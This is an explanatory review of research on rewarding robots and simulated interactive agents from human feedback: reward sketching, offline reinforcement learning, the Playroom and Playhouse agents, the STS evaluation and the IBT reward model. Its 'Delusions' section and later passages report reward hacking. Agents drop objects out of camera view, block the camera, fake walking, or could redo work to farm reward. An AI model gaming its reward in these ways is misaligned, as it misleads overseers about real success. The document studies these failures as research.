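Once trained, the reward model for a task scored every stored frame, including recordings of the robot doing something else. For lifting, sketches of about 2% of the episodes were enough to label all 193 hours of recordings with rewards. An agent then learned from these recordings alone, an approach called batch or offline reinforcement learning. One network estimated the future reward of each action in the recorded situations, and the policy learned to prefer actions with high estimates. Three quarters of each training batch came from the whole dataset and one quarter from the target task.

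The robot moved only between rounds of training, when the researchers ran the most promising agents on it and stored the new episodes. They then sketched rewards for some of them and trained again, repeating this two or three times for each task. After the first round of stacking, the agent picked up the green block and dropped it. After the second, it tried to stack the block, and after the third, it succeeded.

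In the final evaluation, a person watched each attempt and judged whether it succeeded. The "hard" condition had more varied objects and positions, and the "unseen" condition had green objects that had never appeared in training.

| Agent | Lifting: normal / hard / unseen | Stacking: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without the random movements | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
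| Only recordings of the same task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Future reward as a single number | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

The agent for lifting a cloth succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts from random starting positions.

Each condition had only ten starting positions, so a difference of ten percentage points may be a single attempt. Agents that saw only recordings of their own task failed too often for chance to explain it. All the agents used the same reward model, so the failure came from the narrower range of recordings. The last row concerns how the agent estimates future reward. The full method predicts a range of possible totals, which Ibarz and colleagues had tried in Atari but could not make stable.

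Cabi and colleagues write that their agents sometimes outperform people who control the arm remotely. They base this on speed, and show a stacking episode in which the agent finishes sooner than a person. The agent was probably less reliable than people. It failed in 40% of its stacking attempts in the normal condition, while about 15% of the human demonstrations in the data failed, though the conditions differed.

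In a separate experiment, an agent learned to plug a USB key into a computer without using stored data. People provided 100 demonstrations with sketches, and an annotator gave feedback by adding about 65 more sketches while the agent practised. The agent's average success rate over three runs passed 80% within eight hours, or at most 288,000 steps. The task was narrow, because the gripper always started within a 6-centimetre cube, but the result shows that a real robot can learn from human feedback in a working day.

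### Delusions

Reward hacking was common in the early rounds. Cabi and colleagues call the reward-model errors that agents exploited "delusions". To fix one, an annotator sketched some of the episodes that showed it, and the researchers trained a new reward model and a new agent. Because the reward model stayed frozen while each agent trained, the researchers could discover a delusion only when they ran the finished agent on the robot. This process is slower than the online feedback in Atari, and the robot may also damage something before anyone notices the exploit.

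The paper does not describe particular delusions, but Denil, who worked on it, shows some in simulation in a paper with Xu. Their reward models learned from correct rewards for a limited set of recordings. In a lifting task, the agent dropped the object while its gripper was outside the camera's view, and the reward stayed high. In a stacking task, the agent blocked the camera's view of all the objects. A simulated walker earned reward for holding a walking pose without moving. Taking the lowest score from several reward models helped the walker at first, but its performance soon got worse because none of the models was reliable in unfamiliar states.

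Xu and Denil added a second network that learned to recognise states similar to the labelled ones, and set the reward to zero for all other states. This network used the same η method, with the agent's states as the unlabelled mixture. In the lifting task, agents trained this way did about as well as agents with the true reward. However, an agent gets no reward for a good solution that looks unlike anything in the labelled recordings.

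### Whether every frame needs a label

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, tested how much of this detail an agent needs. Konyushkova and several co-authors had worked on the sketching project. The team used four tasks with a simulated arm, about 8,000 recorded episodes per task, and labels from the simulator instead of people. One method had only a set of successful demonstrations, without the times at which success occurred. It first labeled every frame after a fixed time a success and every earlier frame a non-success. It then split the recordings into two halves, trained a reward model on each, and used each model to correct the other half's labels, repeating this several times.

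With 181 to 371 demonstrations per task, this method matched one that used frame-by-frame labels for 16 to 47 episodes. Frame-by-frame labels are therefore most useful when successful recordings are scarce. Behavioural cloning scored only one third to two thirds as much as an agent with the true reward.

Konyushkova and colleagues also found that their agents learned useful behaviour from imperfect reward models. This is probably because their algorithm copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated value, so the agent has little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model. The new agents that exploited frozen reward models in Atari, by contrast, could explore freely.

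## Interactive agents trained by imitation, and how people judged them, 2020–2022

In 2018 a program generated the instructions for the grid world, and in 2019 researchers chose each of the robot's tasks in advance, but people who share a room with a robot would ask it for whatever they liked. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team studied this situation in a simulated room (*Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, Abramson, Ahuja, Barr and colleagues, 2020). The team thought human judgement was the right measure of success there, but it trained its first agents to copy people and left learning from judgements for later.

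### The Playroom and its language games

The simulated room, called the Playroom, contains furniture, toys and household objects. It is L-shaped, so parts of it are often out of sight. For every episode, a program picks a new size for the room and new objects, colours and positions. Two players each control a robot with a keyboard and mouse. They can walk, look around, pick things up and send each other typed messages.

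One player, the setter, gives an instruction or asks a question, and the other, the solver, carries it out or answers. At the start, the setter sees a prompt such as "Ask the other player to lift something", sometimes with a hint such as "Try to refer to objects by colour". The setter then explores the room and types an instruction that suits it. The setter ends the episode when the solver has succeeded or clearly failed, or the program ends it after two minutes. The team called these episodes language games, a term inspired by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. It wrote 24 prompts and up to ten hints, which gave it some control over the mix of skills in the recordings while the players chose the words.

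Contractors played 610,608 episodes, swapping roles every half hour and partners every hour. The recordings contain 320,144 different setter utterances, with an average length of 7.5 words. Episodes lasted 55 seconds on average and about a year in total. The team reports about two years, presumably because it counts each player's time separately.

In one episode, the setter looks at a red toy aeroplane and asks the solver to "please lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver finds a blue keyboard next to the table and lifts it. The team counted this as a success, since the keyboard also fits the description.

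### The argument for imitating first

People could in principle judge an untrained agent's attempts from the start, as raters had in 2017. The team argued that this would waste almost all of their time, because an untrained agent hardly ever succeeds. If a share p of attempts succeed, a verdict of success or failure carries at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. For an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, H is 0.011 bits. For an agent that succeeds half the time, it is 1 bit, nearly 90 times as much. If attempts lasted as long as the average episode, a person would watch the weaker agent for about 15 hours before seeing one success.

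This limit applies when raters judge only success or failure. A rater comparing two failures can still say which was better. The team accepted that such comparisons could get an untrained agent started, but expected progress to stall early, when most changes in behaviour make no visible difference. The results for Montezuma's Revenge in the 2018 experiment fit this expectation, but those for the simulated robots of 2017, which learned to run and hop from random movement, do not. The argument therefore depends on how rarely random behaviour makes progress, and in the Playroom it has almost no chance of completing a request.

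The team's other argument uses the performance difference lemma, a theorem about the gap between the rewards an expert and an agent earn. The gap is a sum over every action in every situation the expert encounters. Each term is the expert's probability of choosing the action minus the agent's, multiplied by the reward the agent would go on to earn after that action and weighted by how often the expert encounters the situation.

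If the instruction is to put a teddy bear on the bed, the expert soon stands next to the bed holding the bear, so the gap between expert and agent depends partly on what the agent would do there. An untrained agent almost never gets that far, so it gets almost no practice or feedback at letting go of the bear. To reach the expert's situations often, it would already have to play well. Imitation avoids this problem because recordings show the agent what the expert does in those situations. If the agent learns to make the same choices, the gap disappears. DeepMind (2022) wrote that without imitation, agents "just move randomly and speak nonsense".

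The team did not test this argument by training a Playroom agent from scratch on human judgements, and imitation also required a great deal of human work. Judgements also become less informative when an agent is very good. At a success rate of 93%, about the rate for human solvers, each judgement of success or failure provides at most 0.37 bits of information. Such judgements are therefore most useful at intermediate success rates, and imitation was meant to get the agent there.

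### How the 2020 agent learned

The agent receives the typed messages and a small image of the room. It decides fifteen times a second whether to move, turn its view, grab something or say a word. A single network learns both roles by behavioural cloning, and plays the setter whenever it receives a prompt.

A known weakness of behavioural cloning is that errors can compound. Suppose a policy makes a mistake on one step in a thousand, and an episode lasts 100 steps. If each mistake spoils only its own step, the expected loss is 0.1 steps. If a mistake takes the agent into a situation that no recording covers, and it never recovers, the expected loss is about 5 steps. Doubling the episode's length doubles the first loss but roughly quadruples the second.

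Speech caused another problem. Setters usually spoke once per episode, so only about one step in 2,000 contained a language example, while examples of movement were far more common. With behavioural cloning alone, the agent's language stayed very poor however long it trained. The team added two extra training tasks that use every step of a recording:

- **Matching vision and language.** The network sees an image together with an instruction, and predicts whether they come from the same episode. In half the cases, the instruction comes from a different episode. A player who has been told to "lift a red robot" is probably looking at something red, so the network has to learn which words go with which sights. This is self-supervised learning, because the recordings themselves provide the right answers.
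- **Naming objects in view.** The network predicts whether, for example, a yellow duck is on the screen. The right answers come from the simulator, so outside a simulation people would have to label images.

The team also used reinforcement learning, with a reward based on GAIL, the imitation method from which AGILE took its idea. A second network, the discriminator, receives about a second of the solver's view along with the instruction, and estimates the probability D that the player is a person. The agent's reward at each step is −ln(1 − D), which is 2.3 when D is 0.9 and 0.1 when D is 0.1. Unlike AGILE's reward model, the discriminator learns from whole recordings of people, so the agent also earns reward for acting like a person on the way to the goal. Nobody has to judge the agent, because the training labels record only whether a person or the agent was playing.

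A discriminator can tell people from agents by details that have nothing to do with the task, such as the exact colour of a few pixels in one recording. The team therefore randomly cropped, rotated, shifted and slanted the images, and gave the matching task 100 times the weight in the discriminator's training. When a discriminator still overfitted and mistook unfamiliar recordings of people for recordings of an agent, the agent trained with it usually behaved badly.

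In one episode, the setter asked the agent to put a white robot on the bed, and the discriminator gave rewards when the agent found the robot and when it put the robot down. The researchers then changed the colour in the instruction to one that no robot in the room had and ran the discriminator on the same episode, and it gave little reward. This is only one example, but it suggests the discriminator compared the behaviour with the instruction.

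During reinforcement learning, one copy of the agent played the setter and another played the solver, and only the solver learned from the reward. Early in training, the agent setter's instructions were often impossible to carry out, so in half the episodes the team recreated the room from a recording and replayed the human setter's actions step by step while the agent played the solver.

### What each part contributed

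The team first tested the parts of the training method on a simple task, putting a named object on a bed. An agent trained only on the discriminator's reward, which was learned from recordings, never improved on its random starting point, even with the matching task. An agent trained only by behavioural cloning put objects on the bed but picked them at random. Adding either the discriminator or the extra tasks to behavioural cloning helped, and adding both worked best.

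The agents ranked in the same order on the full language games. Raters watched about 10,000 episodes of each agent and marked each episode as a success or a failure. A program scored the tests in the last three columns of the table: lifting a named object, putting one object near another, and counting objects.

| Agent | Success as solver, judged by people | Lift | Position | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
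| Behavioural cloning alone | 20% | 13% | 14% | 27% |
| With the two extra tasks | 37% | 55% | 19% | 34% |
| With the discriminator's reward as well | 47% | 76% | 32% | 32% |
| With replayed human setters as well | 57% | 79% | 37% | 28% |
| People | over 90% | 93% | 65% | 85% |

Agents that could not see, or could not read the instructions, succeeded in less than 5% of episodes. In the counting test, however, the full agent scored 28%, the same as an agent without vision. It could have reached that score by guessing, since most correct answers were zero, one or two.

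When the best agent played both roles, raters approved of both its instruction and its solution in 40% of episodes, compared with 10% for behavioural cloning alone. When people set the tasks in live play, it succeeded 59% of the time. By the earlier formula, a human verdict on such an agent can carry almost a full bit of information, so the 2020 work brought agents to the point where human judgements are most informative.

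Skills learned from the recordings also carried over from one request to another. The team removed all of the roughly 23,000 episodes that contained an orange duck, but kept those with other orange objects or ducks of other colors. The resulting agent was almost as good at lifting orange ducks as an agent trained on all the episodes. In another test, agents trained on only one eighth of the episodes about placing objects. Those that also trained on the other kinds of request reached 60% of the performance they reached with all the data, while those that didn't reached 7%. Because the same recordings help with many tasks, imitation is cheaper than it first appears.

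Each doubling of the data raised the scores on the automatic tests by about the same amount, so the team expected more recordings to close much of the gap to human performance. But agents trained by imitation also copy people's misspellings, clumsiness and lapses of attention, because nothing in the training separates skill from error. The team planned to use human judgements to correct this.

### The 2021 agent

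*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Abramson, Ahuja, Brussee and colleagues, 2021) describes the next agent, MIA (Multimodal Interactive Agent), and its environment, the Playhouse, which replaced the single room with several connected ones, such as a living room, a pantry and a bathroom. Each five-minute episode contained about four instructions. Some setters followed prompts and others made up their own requests, such as asking the solver to hit a tennis ball off a stool so that it rolled near the clock.

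| | Playroom, 2020 | Playhouse, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | 610,608 | 310,075 |
| Length of an episode | 55 seconds on average | 5 minutes |
| Total length of the games | about 1 year | 2.9 years |
| Different setter utterances | 320,144 | 778,808 |

The training was simpler than in 2020. The team dropped the discriminator, reinforcement learning and the simulator's object labels, leaving only behavioural cloning and the task of matching vision and language. It trained MIA only as a solver. The network was larger, with about 57 million adjustable weights, and received more detailed images of the room. MIA processed a new image 3.75 times a second and planned its next eight movements each time, instead of processing one before every action as in 2020.

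Removing any of these parts made MIA worse. The researchers were not sure why planning several movements at once helped. They suggested that images further apart in time differ more, which may make them easier to learn from, or that the agent learns short sequences of movements it can reuse. On the 2020 recordings, MIA beat the Playroom agent trained with behavioural cloning and the two extra tasks by an average of 20% on the automatic tests. The team did not report comparing MIA with the best 2020 agent, so it is unclear whether a discriminator would still have helped MIA.

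In live play, MIA succeeded in just over 70% of interactions, about 75% of the rate for human solvers. The abstract gives 75% as the success rate itself, apparently confusing the two figures. Players did not try to trick MIA or look for its weaknesses, so the result only reflects its performance with cooperative users. The 2022 agent in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which was also trained on human judgements, reached 92% or 93% of the human rate.

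The team also tested how quickly MIA could learn a new object and a new verb. It had never seen a drum, but with fewer than 12 hours of demonstrations it reached its best performance at lifting one and naming its colour. About an hour of demonstrations was enough for it to learn the verb "to clear", meaning to remove everything from a table or shelf. MIA could combine familiar words and objects, but it needed examples of an unfamiliar action, and it could not follow the instruction to clear at all before these demonstrations.

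When it announced MIA, DeepMind (2021) said it hoped to refine the agent with human feedback later. That would require a reliable way to tell whether a change had improved the agent, and finding one turned out to be difficult.

### Automatic measures

The easiest way to evaluate an agent is to measure how well it predicts people's actions in recordings it has not trained on, but this was a poor guide to success. In 2020, agents trained with the discriminator predicted people's actions worse than agents trained without it, but carried out instructions better. In 2021, the team found that stopping MIA's training when its predictions were best always produced a worse agent than training for longer.

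One reason is that the measure weights every action equally. Players in the Playhouse were idle about 69% of the time, so an agent can predict most steps correctly by predicting no action. Grabbing the right object may take a single step, and an error there hardly changes the average, even though that step decides whether the agent succeeds.

The team also wrote six simple tasks, called scripted probe tasks, that a program could score. They tested going somewhere, lifting, positioning, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether an object was in the room. The scoring rules had the usual problems of hand-written reward functions. In the lifting task, for instance, the agent had to raise the named object above one metre, and it failed if it picked up anything else first. People given the same instructions but not the scoring rules scored only 65% on positioning and 73% on colours.

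Some of these errors came from the scoring. A person may call an object "cyan" or "sky blue" when the program accepts only "blue". When the team corrected the scoring of MIA's counting task, the results changed by up to 30%. The researchers noted that an agent trained on such scores would learn these faults. An agent can also do well on one of these tasks without being much use to people, for example by learning to move objects but not to speak.

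### Judgement by people

Live interaction comes closest to what the team wanted to measure. A person plays the setter for five minutes and judges whether the agent carried out each request. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022) reports about 2,200 such episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play.

Live scores are also hard to compare. Setters think of different requests, and the same person may judge differently from one session to the next. Setters gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, which made those agents look better than they were. An agent also has to run in real time to take part, and the largest version of MIA was too slow.

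In 2020, the team had also used a faster method, in which the agent responded to a replayed human setter and raters watched the video afterwards, skipping through it if they wished. The team adapted the reward-sketching tool that Cabi and colleagues had built for robots. Drawing a full curve took too long, and raters drew inconsistent curves for different kinds of request, so the team asked them only to mark the moment when the agent succeeded. When several people judged the same episode of human play, about nine in ten of their verdicts agreed with the majority. The success rates from these videos were close to those from live play, at 57% and 59% for the best agent.

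### A network that predicts the verdict

Even rating videos takes human time for every new agent, so the 2020 team trained networks to predict people's judgments. The best model took 32 frames from an episode and the setter's instruction, and estimated the probability that a person would judge the episode a success. The team trained it only on judgments of human solvers carrying out instructions.

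People succeeded in 93% of these episodes, so a network that always predicted success would be right 93% of the time. The team therefore measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the network identifies correctly. Such a network would score 50% on this measure. The evaluation model reached 82% on human episodes but only 62% on the best agent's episodes. Additional human raters averaged 90%.

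The model did much better at judging whole agents than individual episodes. When the success rates it predicted for each agent were plotted against the rates according to people, the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is because many of the model's mistakes on individual episodes cancel out over thousands of them. The agents also ranged from nearly random to fairly capable, and large differences are easier to detect than small ones.

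The researchers suggested that agents could later train directly on such a model. This would be a harder test of the model than ranking agents, because reinforcement learning rewards individual episodes. A balanced accuracy of 62% would give the agent many mistaken rewards, and the Atari experiments had shown that training can steer agents toward a reward model's mistakes. An early evaluation model for questions and answers was also much less accurate and predicted too many successes.

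Some of the difficulty came from training a network only on people's episodes. People rarely failed, and when they did, it was often in different ways from agents. Success also came near the end of people's recordings, because human setters ended an episode soon after the solver succeeded. It came earlier in the agents' episodes, which continued for a fixed time.

### The Standardised Test Suite

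By 2022 the team had a method that kept human judges but gave every agent the same situations. The Standardised Test Suite (STS) works as follows:

1. Researchers choose scenarios from recordings of two people playing together that no agent has trained on. The first version had 160 scenarios, ten in each of 16 categories, with a range of difficulty.
2. For each scenario, the simulator recreates the room and replays the recording up to a chosen moment, usually when the setter has given the instruction. During the replay, the agent receives the images and messages but has to act exactly as the person did.
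3. The agent then takes control and continues for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 continuations per agent.
4. Raters watch the videos and mark the first moment of success or failure. The agent's score is the share of continuations that succeed.

In one scenario, the setter asked the solver to touch the candle to the right of a yellow candle with a pillow. A successful agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. Another agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. This agent had apparently learned what "touch" and "yellow candle" mean but not how the parts of the request fit together, which a success rate alone would not have shown.

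The STS took less than a sixth of the human hours needed for live evaluation. The team evaluated 5.5 times as many agents per month with 25% fewer annotators, and tested more than 500 agents. Because the situations are fixed, weak agents no longer get easier instructions. The ten repetitions show how consistently an agent handles the same request.

A faster test is useful only if it ranks agents the way people rank them in live play. The team measured this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

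| Measure | Rank correlation with live judgements |
|---|---|
| STS | 0.81 |
| Scripted probe tasks | 0.64 |
| Prediction of human actions | 0.46 |

This supports the STS as the best of the three, but the comparison was small. The reported significance levels imply about twenty agents, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.64 is uncertain. The team also could not check its largest agent's score against live judgements, because that agent was too slow for live play.

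Raters made mistakes here too, with a balanced accuracy close to 90% on episodes with known answers. The average annotator who attempted the scenarios succeeded in only about 73% of cases, while experts could reach almost 100%. The team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, most often for not trying at all. The other 41 were caused by rating problems, such as a rater being too strict or mislabelling a success. An agent that reaches the "average human" score on the STS has therefore matched people who were sometimes inattentive, and is still well below what a careful person can do.

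Guessing also raised some scores. An agent without vision did reasonably well on questions, many of which have only a few possible answers, but failed almost completely on instructions. Since the team used the same scenarios to choose among hundreds of agents, some of the improvement may be specific to those scenarios. The researchers planned to add new versions of the scenarios and to keep checking how well the scores correlated with live play.

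The method requires returning a world to an exact earlier state. A simulator can do this, though it took the team considerable engineering work. It is impractical with a real robot in a real house. The setter also does nothing after the agent takes over, so the suite cannot test whether an agent can hand an object to someone or use the answer to a clarifying question. Asking such questions was one of the behaviours that had set MIA apart from the 2020 agent.

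## The 2022 reward model built from marked moments

By 2022 the Interactive Agents Team could measure whether a change had improved its agents. MIA succeeded often enough for people's judgements of it to be informative, but the team still had no reward to train it on. The networks the team had built in 2020 predicted one judgement for a whole episode, and reinforcement learning works faster when rewards come soon after the actions that earned them. The team therefore wanted a reward model that scores every moment, and first had to decide what to ask people.

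### Why the team gave up side-by-side comparison

In the Atari experiments, raters compared two clips of the same game, but two Playhouse episodes usually have different rooms, objects, conversations and tasks. Suppose that in one episode the agent drops a roll of tissue on the way to the bathtub, and in the other it miscounts the beds. A rater can easily see what went wrong in each, but has no good way to decide which episode is better. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this an "apples vs. oranges" problem.

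The usual solution is to have the agent attempt the same task twice from the same start. This is easy with a language model, which can answer the same text twice, but hard with a robot, and long attempts diverge anyway. The Playhouse is a simulator, so the team could have restored a situation exactly, as it did for the STS. But it argued for a method that would also work where this is impossible. It based its case against side-by-side comparison on its experience in the Playhouse and did not report a test.

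Side-by-side comparison also often fails when two behaviours are too similar. *DAPPER* (2025) asked people to compare pairs of robot behaviours, and they could not tell the difference in about 60% of the most similar pairs. When people did state a preference, more than 80% of their answers were correct at every level of similarity.

The 2022 team compared different moments of a single episode, which share the same room and conversation. Cabi and colleagues had done this for robots by having annotators sketch a curve over the whole episode, but the 2022 team asked annotators to mark only the moments that mattered.

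Later evidence supports learning from moments rather than whole attempts. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) started with a reward model trained on recordings of successful robot tasks, with the share of time elapsed as the measure of progress. They then trained it further on extra recordings, using either rankings of whole attempts or rankings of moments within an attempt, such as placing the moment after a robot drops a cup below the moment before. Agents trained on the resulting rewards in four simulated tasks, with five runs per task. Averaged over training, they succeeded 36.7% of the time with comparisons of moments, 19.4% with comparisons of whole attempts, and 19.6% with neither. This result does not count against the 2017 method, whose raters compared clips of one or two seconds, not whole attempts.

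### The recordings and the marks

Raters watched three types of recording:

- **Two people playing together.** These mostly show long stretches of good behaviour.
- **A person giving instructions to an agent.** The agent was trained by imitation, like MIA. The setter either followed a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to hand you something", or made up a request.
- **A person giving instructions to an agent while a second person supervises.** The second person, called the co-pilot, saw the room through the agent's eyes and had instructions to take over when the agent clearly failed, finish the task, and hand back control.

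During a takeover, the system blocked the agent's own actions and gave it the co-pilot's actions as if they were its own, so that its memory matched what had happened. These recordings show the agent's mistakes and how a person would correct them. The system also recorded who was in control at each moment, which helped the team find difficult situations for the STS.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the team did not treat a takeover itself as a judgement. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) shows that it could have provided information. Wang used 876 takeovers by 120 people supervising a robot arm, and assumed that the robot's behaviour gets worse leading up to a takeover and that the person's correction is better than what the robot was about to do. Comparisons based on the first assumption were good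 at predicting when a person would step in, and those based on the second were good at identifying the person's goal. Wang has not yet used the learned values to train a robot.

Raters moved the mouse left and right to scan through a video showing the solver's view and the messages, and clicked on moments of progress or regression. Progress meant completing the instruction or getting closer to completing it. Regression meant making a clear mistake or doing something irrelevant.

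The team gave raters the example of an instruction to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf counted as progress. Picking up a different object, wandering into another room, putting the duck somewhere else, saying random words and knocking things over counted as regression. Raters also marked whether each of the solver's messages was correct and relevant. If the setter asked the solver to put the ball in the box, and the solver asked whether to use the white or the red one, the question counted as progress.

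Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per five-minute episode. Watching every episode once at normal speed would take about 30,000 hours, roughly 15 years of full-time work, although raters could skip through the videos. The Atari experiments had used fewer than 7,000 comparisons per game. The Playhouse covers far more tasks than one game, but the method still required a lot of human labor.

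Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2 raters per episode. When a lone rater makes a mistake, no other rater's marks can offset it in that episode, and the reward model can only average it out over many similar episodes. The paper shows one episode that six people marked, but doesn't report an overall rate of agreement between raters.

### From marks to rewards

The reward model receives the images and messages of an episode up to a given moment and outputs one number, the utility U. The number should rise when a rater marks progress and fall when a rater marks regression. For every pair of moments in an episode, an earlier one t₁ and a later one t₂, the loss depends on the marks between them:

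- **Only progress:** −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁))
- **Only regression:** −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂))
- **No marks:** C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))²
- **Both kinds:** the team ignored the pair.

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns a difference in utility into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry formula used in 2017, applied to two moments instead of two clips. The team named its version the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model, after economists' term for choices between the present and the future. The equation in the paper's main text omits the case with no marks, so the list follows the pseudocode in the appendix. The paper does not give a value for C, the weight of that case.

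Suppose the model assigns utilities of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.7 to three moments, A, B and C′. A rater marked progress between A and B, perhaps because the agent picked up a duck, and regression between B and C′, because it dropped the duck.

| Pair | Mark between them | Change in utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Progress | +1.0 | −ln σ(1.0) = 0.313 |
| B to C′ | Regression | −0.5 | −ln σ(0.5) = 0.474 |
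| A to C′ | Both | +0.5 | Ignored |

The loss is higher for the drop because the model lowered the utility by only 0.5, so training would make the drop larger. If a fourth moment, D, has a utility of 0.9 and no mark separates it from C′, that pair adds C × 0.2² = 0.04C to the loss, and training would bring the two utilities closer together. The pair B and D also counts, because the only mark between them is negative. A few marks therefore produce labels for many pairs.

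The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). In the example, the agent earns +1.0 for picking up the duck and −0.5 for dropping it. These rewards add up to 0.5, the net change in utility from 0.2 to 0.7. Over a whole episode, the intermediate utilities cancel, so the total reward is the final utility minus the first.

Despite this cancellation, the agent could still earn reward by repeatedly undoing and redoing its work. The cancellation would prevent this if the utility depended only on the state of the room, but the IBT model takes the whole episode so far as input, so the utility need not return to the same value when the room returns to the same state. If every pick-up added 1.0 and every drop took away only 0.5, the agent would gain 0.5 each time it dropped the duck and picked it up again. Accurate negative marks are therefore as important as accurate positive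 ones.

The case with no marks keeps the utility flat between events, so the agent does not earn reward just because time passes. It also affects the size of the rewards. For example, if C is 1 and raters mark one type of event as progress 90% of the time and otherwise leave it unmarked, the loss for that event alone is lowest when the utility rises by about 1.11. If they mark it only half the time, the loss is lowest at a rise of about 0.22. The size of a reward depends on how regularly raters mark an event, which may have little to do with how much the event matters.

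Negative marks also distinguish the method from a common way of labelling robot recordings, which assumes that progress rises with time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that this assumption holds for successful demonstrations, and that labels that fall teach a model to register setbacks. With negative marks, the IBT model can also learn from real failures.

Relative judgements can leave the scale of the reward undetermined, however. When Nie and colleagues continued training a reward model only on comparisons within attempts, the average range of its outputs within an attempt shrank to 0.0021, too small to guide an agent. When they also continued training on elapsed time, the average range stayed at 0.51. The IBT model is probably less vulnerable because its loss keeps falling as the gap between its outputs for two marked moments grows, whereas the loss Nie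 and colleagues used reaches zero once the gap exceeds a set margin.

In Wang's study, comparing neighbouring moments generally worked better than comparing all pairs. When the model assumed that behaviour steadily worsened before a takeover, its average error in predicting the time of the takeover was 0.94 seconds with neighbouring moments and 1.14 seconds with all pairs. Wang suggests that the timing of a takeover is better evidence of how behaviour changed from one moment to the next than of how all the earlier moments rank. The finding may not carry over to the IBT model, which has marks throughout an episode and skips pairs with conflicting marks.

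### Extra training and artificial mistakes

The reward model used the same kind of network as the agent, with an added output for the utility, and started from the weights of an agent trained by imitation. The team continued to train it on two of the agent's tasks, copying people's actions and matching images with instructions. It gave these the same weight as the IBT loss and found that both improved the reward model. The reward model remained separate from the agent, unlike the shared networks that had made training unstable in Atari.

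The team also created artificial mistakes for about a third of the episodes, either by replacing the setter's instruction with one from another episode, so that the solver's actions no longer fitted the request, or by replacing something the solver had said with a message from elsewhere. These examples took no human time to make, and they prevent the reward model from ignoring the instruction and rewarding any purposeful behaviour, such as picking up whatever is nearest. Żołna and colleagues had used the same idea in their grid world.

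### A model that predicts the marks directly

The team tried a simpler alternative called the autoregressive model. At each step, it predicts whether a rater would mark progress, mark regression or make no mark, given the mark at the previous step. While the agent trains, the model samples one of the three answers according to their predicted probabilities, and the agent gets +1 for progress, −1 for regression or 0 for no mark.

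Agents trained on these rewards did better than those trained by imitation alone, but significantly worse than those trained with the IBT model, on both the automatic positioning task and the STS. The team did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that marks are rare, so a model can be right at nearly every step by predicting no mark. The same weakness had made predicting people's actions a poor measure of an agent. The random draw also adds noise to the rewards. The IBT model compares moments on either side of a mark, so one click affects many training pairs.

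The comparison was preliminary and covered only two measures, but it showed that the marks were useful even to a weaker model. The agents' improvement therefore did not come entirely from the IBT formula.

### How well the model follows the marks

The evidence that the IBT model agrees with raters comes from a few recordings kept out of its training. In one, the setter asked for a row of yellow fruits. The reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and when it put the fruit on the floor, and fell when it grabbed a red one. Human raters had marked the same moments.

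In another recording, the agent answered a question from the setter. The team reran the reward model on the episode with various wrong answers substituted. The model gave the correct answer a positive reward and the wrong ones negative rewards, penalising plausible wrong answers less than incoherent ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model had been trained on answers swapped in from other episodes, most of which would have been incoherent in their new context. Plausible wrong answers, such as "blue" for a green object, are a harder test and the error a user is more likely to meet.

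The team called this agreement qualitative and did not report how often the reward model predicts new marks correctly. That figure would have shown whether the model handles agents' mistakes better than the 2020 evaluation model, which was trained only on people's episodes.

The most important evidence for the IBT model is how people judged the agents trained on it. Even a good figure would not have shown that the model was fit for training an agent. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) stresses that ordering moments correctly, predicting preferences and producing a good agent are different properties.

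### The problem of short-sighted feedback

The team worried that raters would tend to mark moment-to-moment events, because these are easy to judge. The method also gives every mark the same weight, so a small slip can count as much as a success that took minutes. An agent trained on such marks may avoid a step that raters usually mark as regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. The team presented this as a possible limitation and did not test for it.

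Its instructions to raters show how this could happen. In the orange duck example, wandering into a room other than the bedroom counts as regression. But if the duck is in the pantry, the agent has to go there first. A careful rater would recognise this as progress, while a hurried one might follow the example and mark it as a mistake.

The team discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step, which could make the problem worse. If the agent made 3.75 decisions a second, as MIA did, a reward would lose half its value in about 4.5 seconds. Suppose entering the pantry lowers the utility by 0.5 and picking up the duck ten seconds later raises it by 1.0. At the pantry door, the later reward is worth only 1.0 × 0.96³⁷·⁵ ≈ 0.22, so going in has a value of −0.28. The agent does better by staying outside, although fetching the duck would raise the utility by 0.5 overall. Imitation might still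 lead the agent into the pantry, because people in the recordings go there when they need to.

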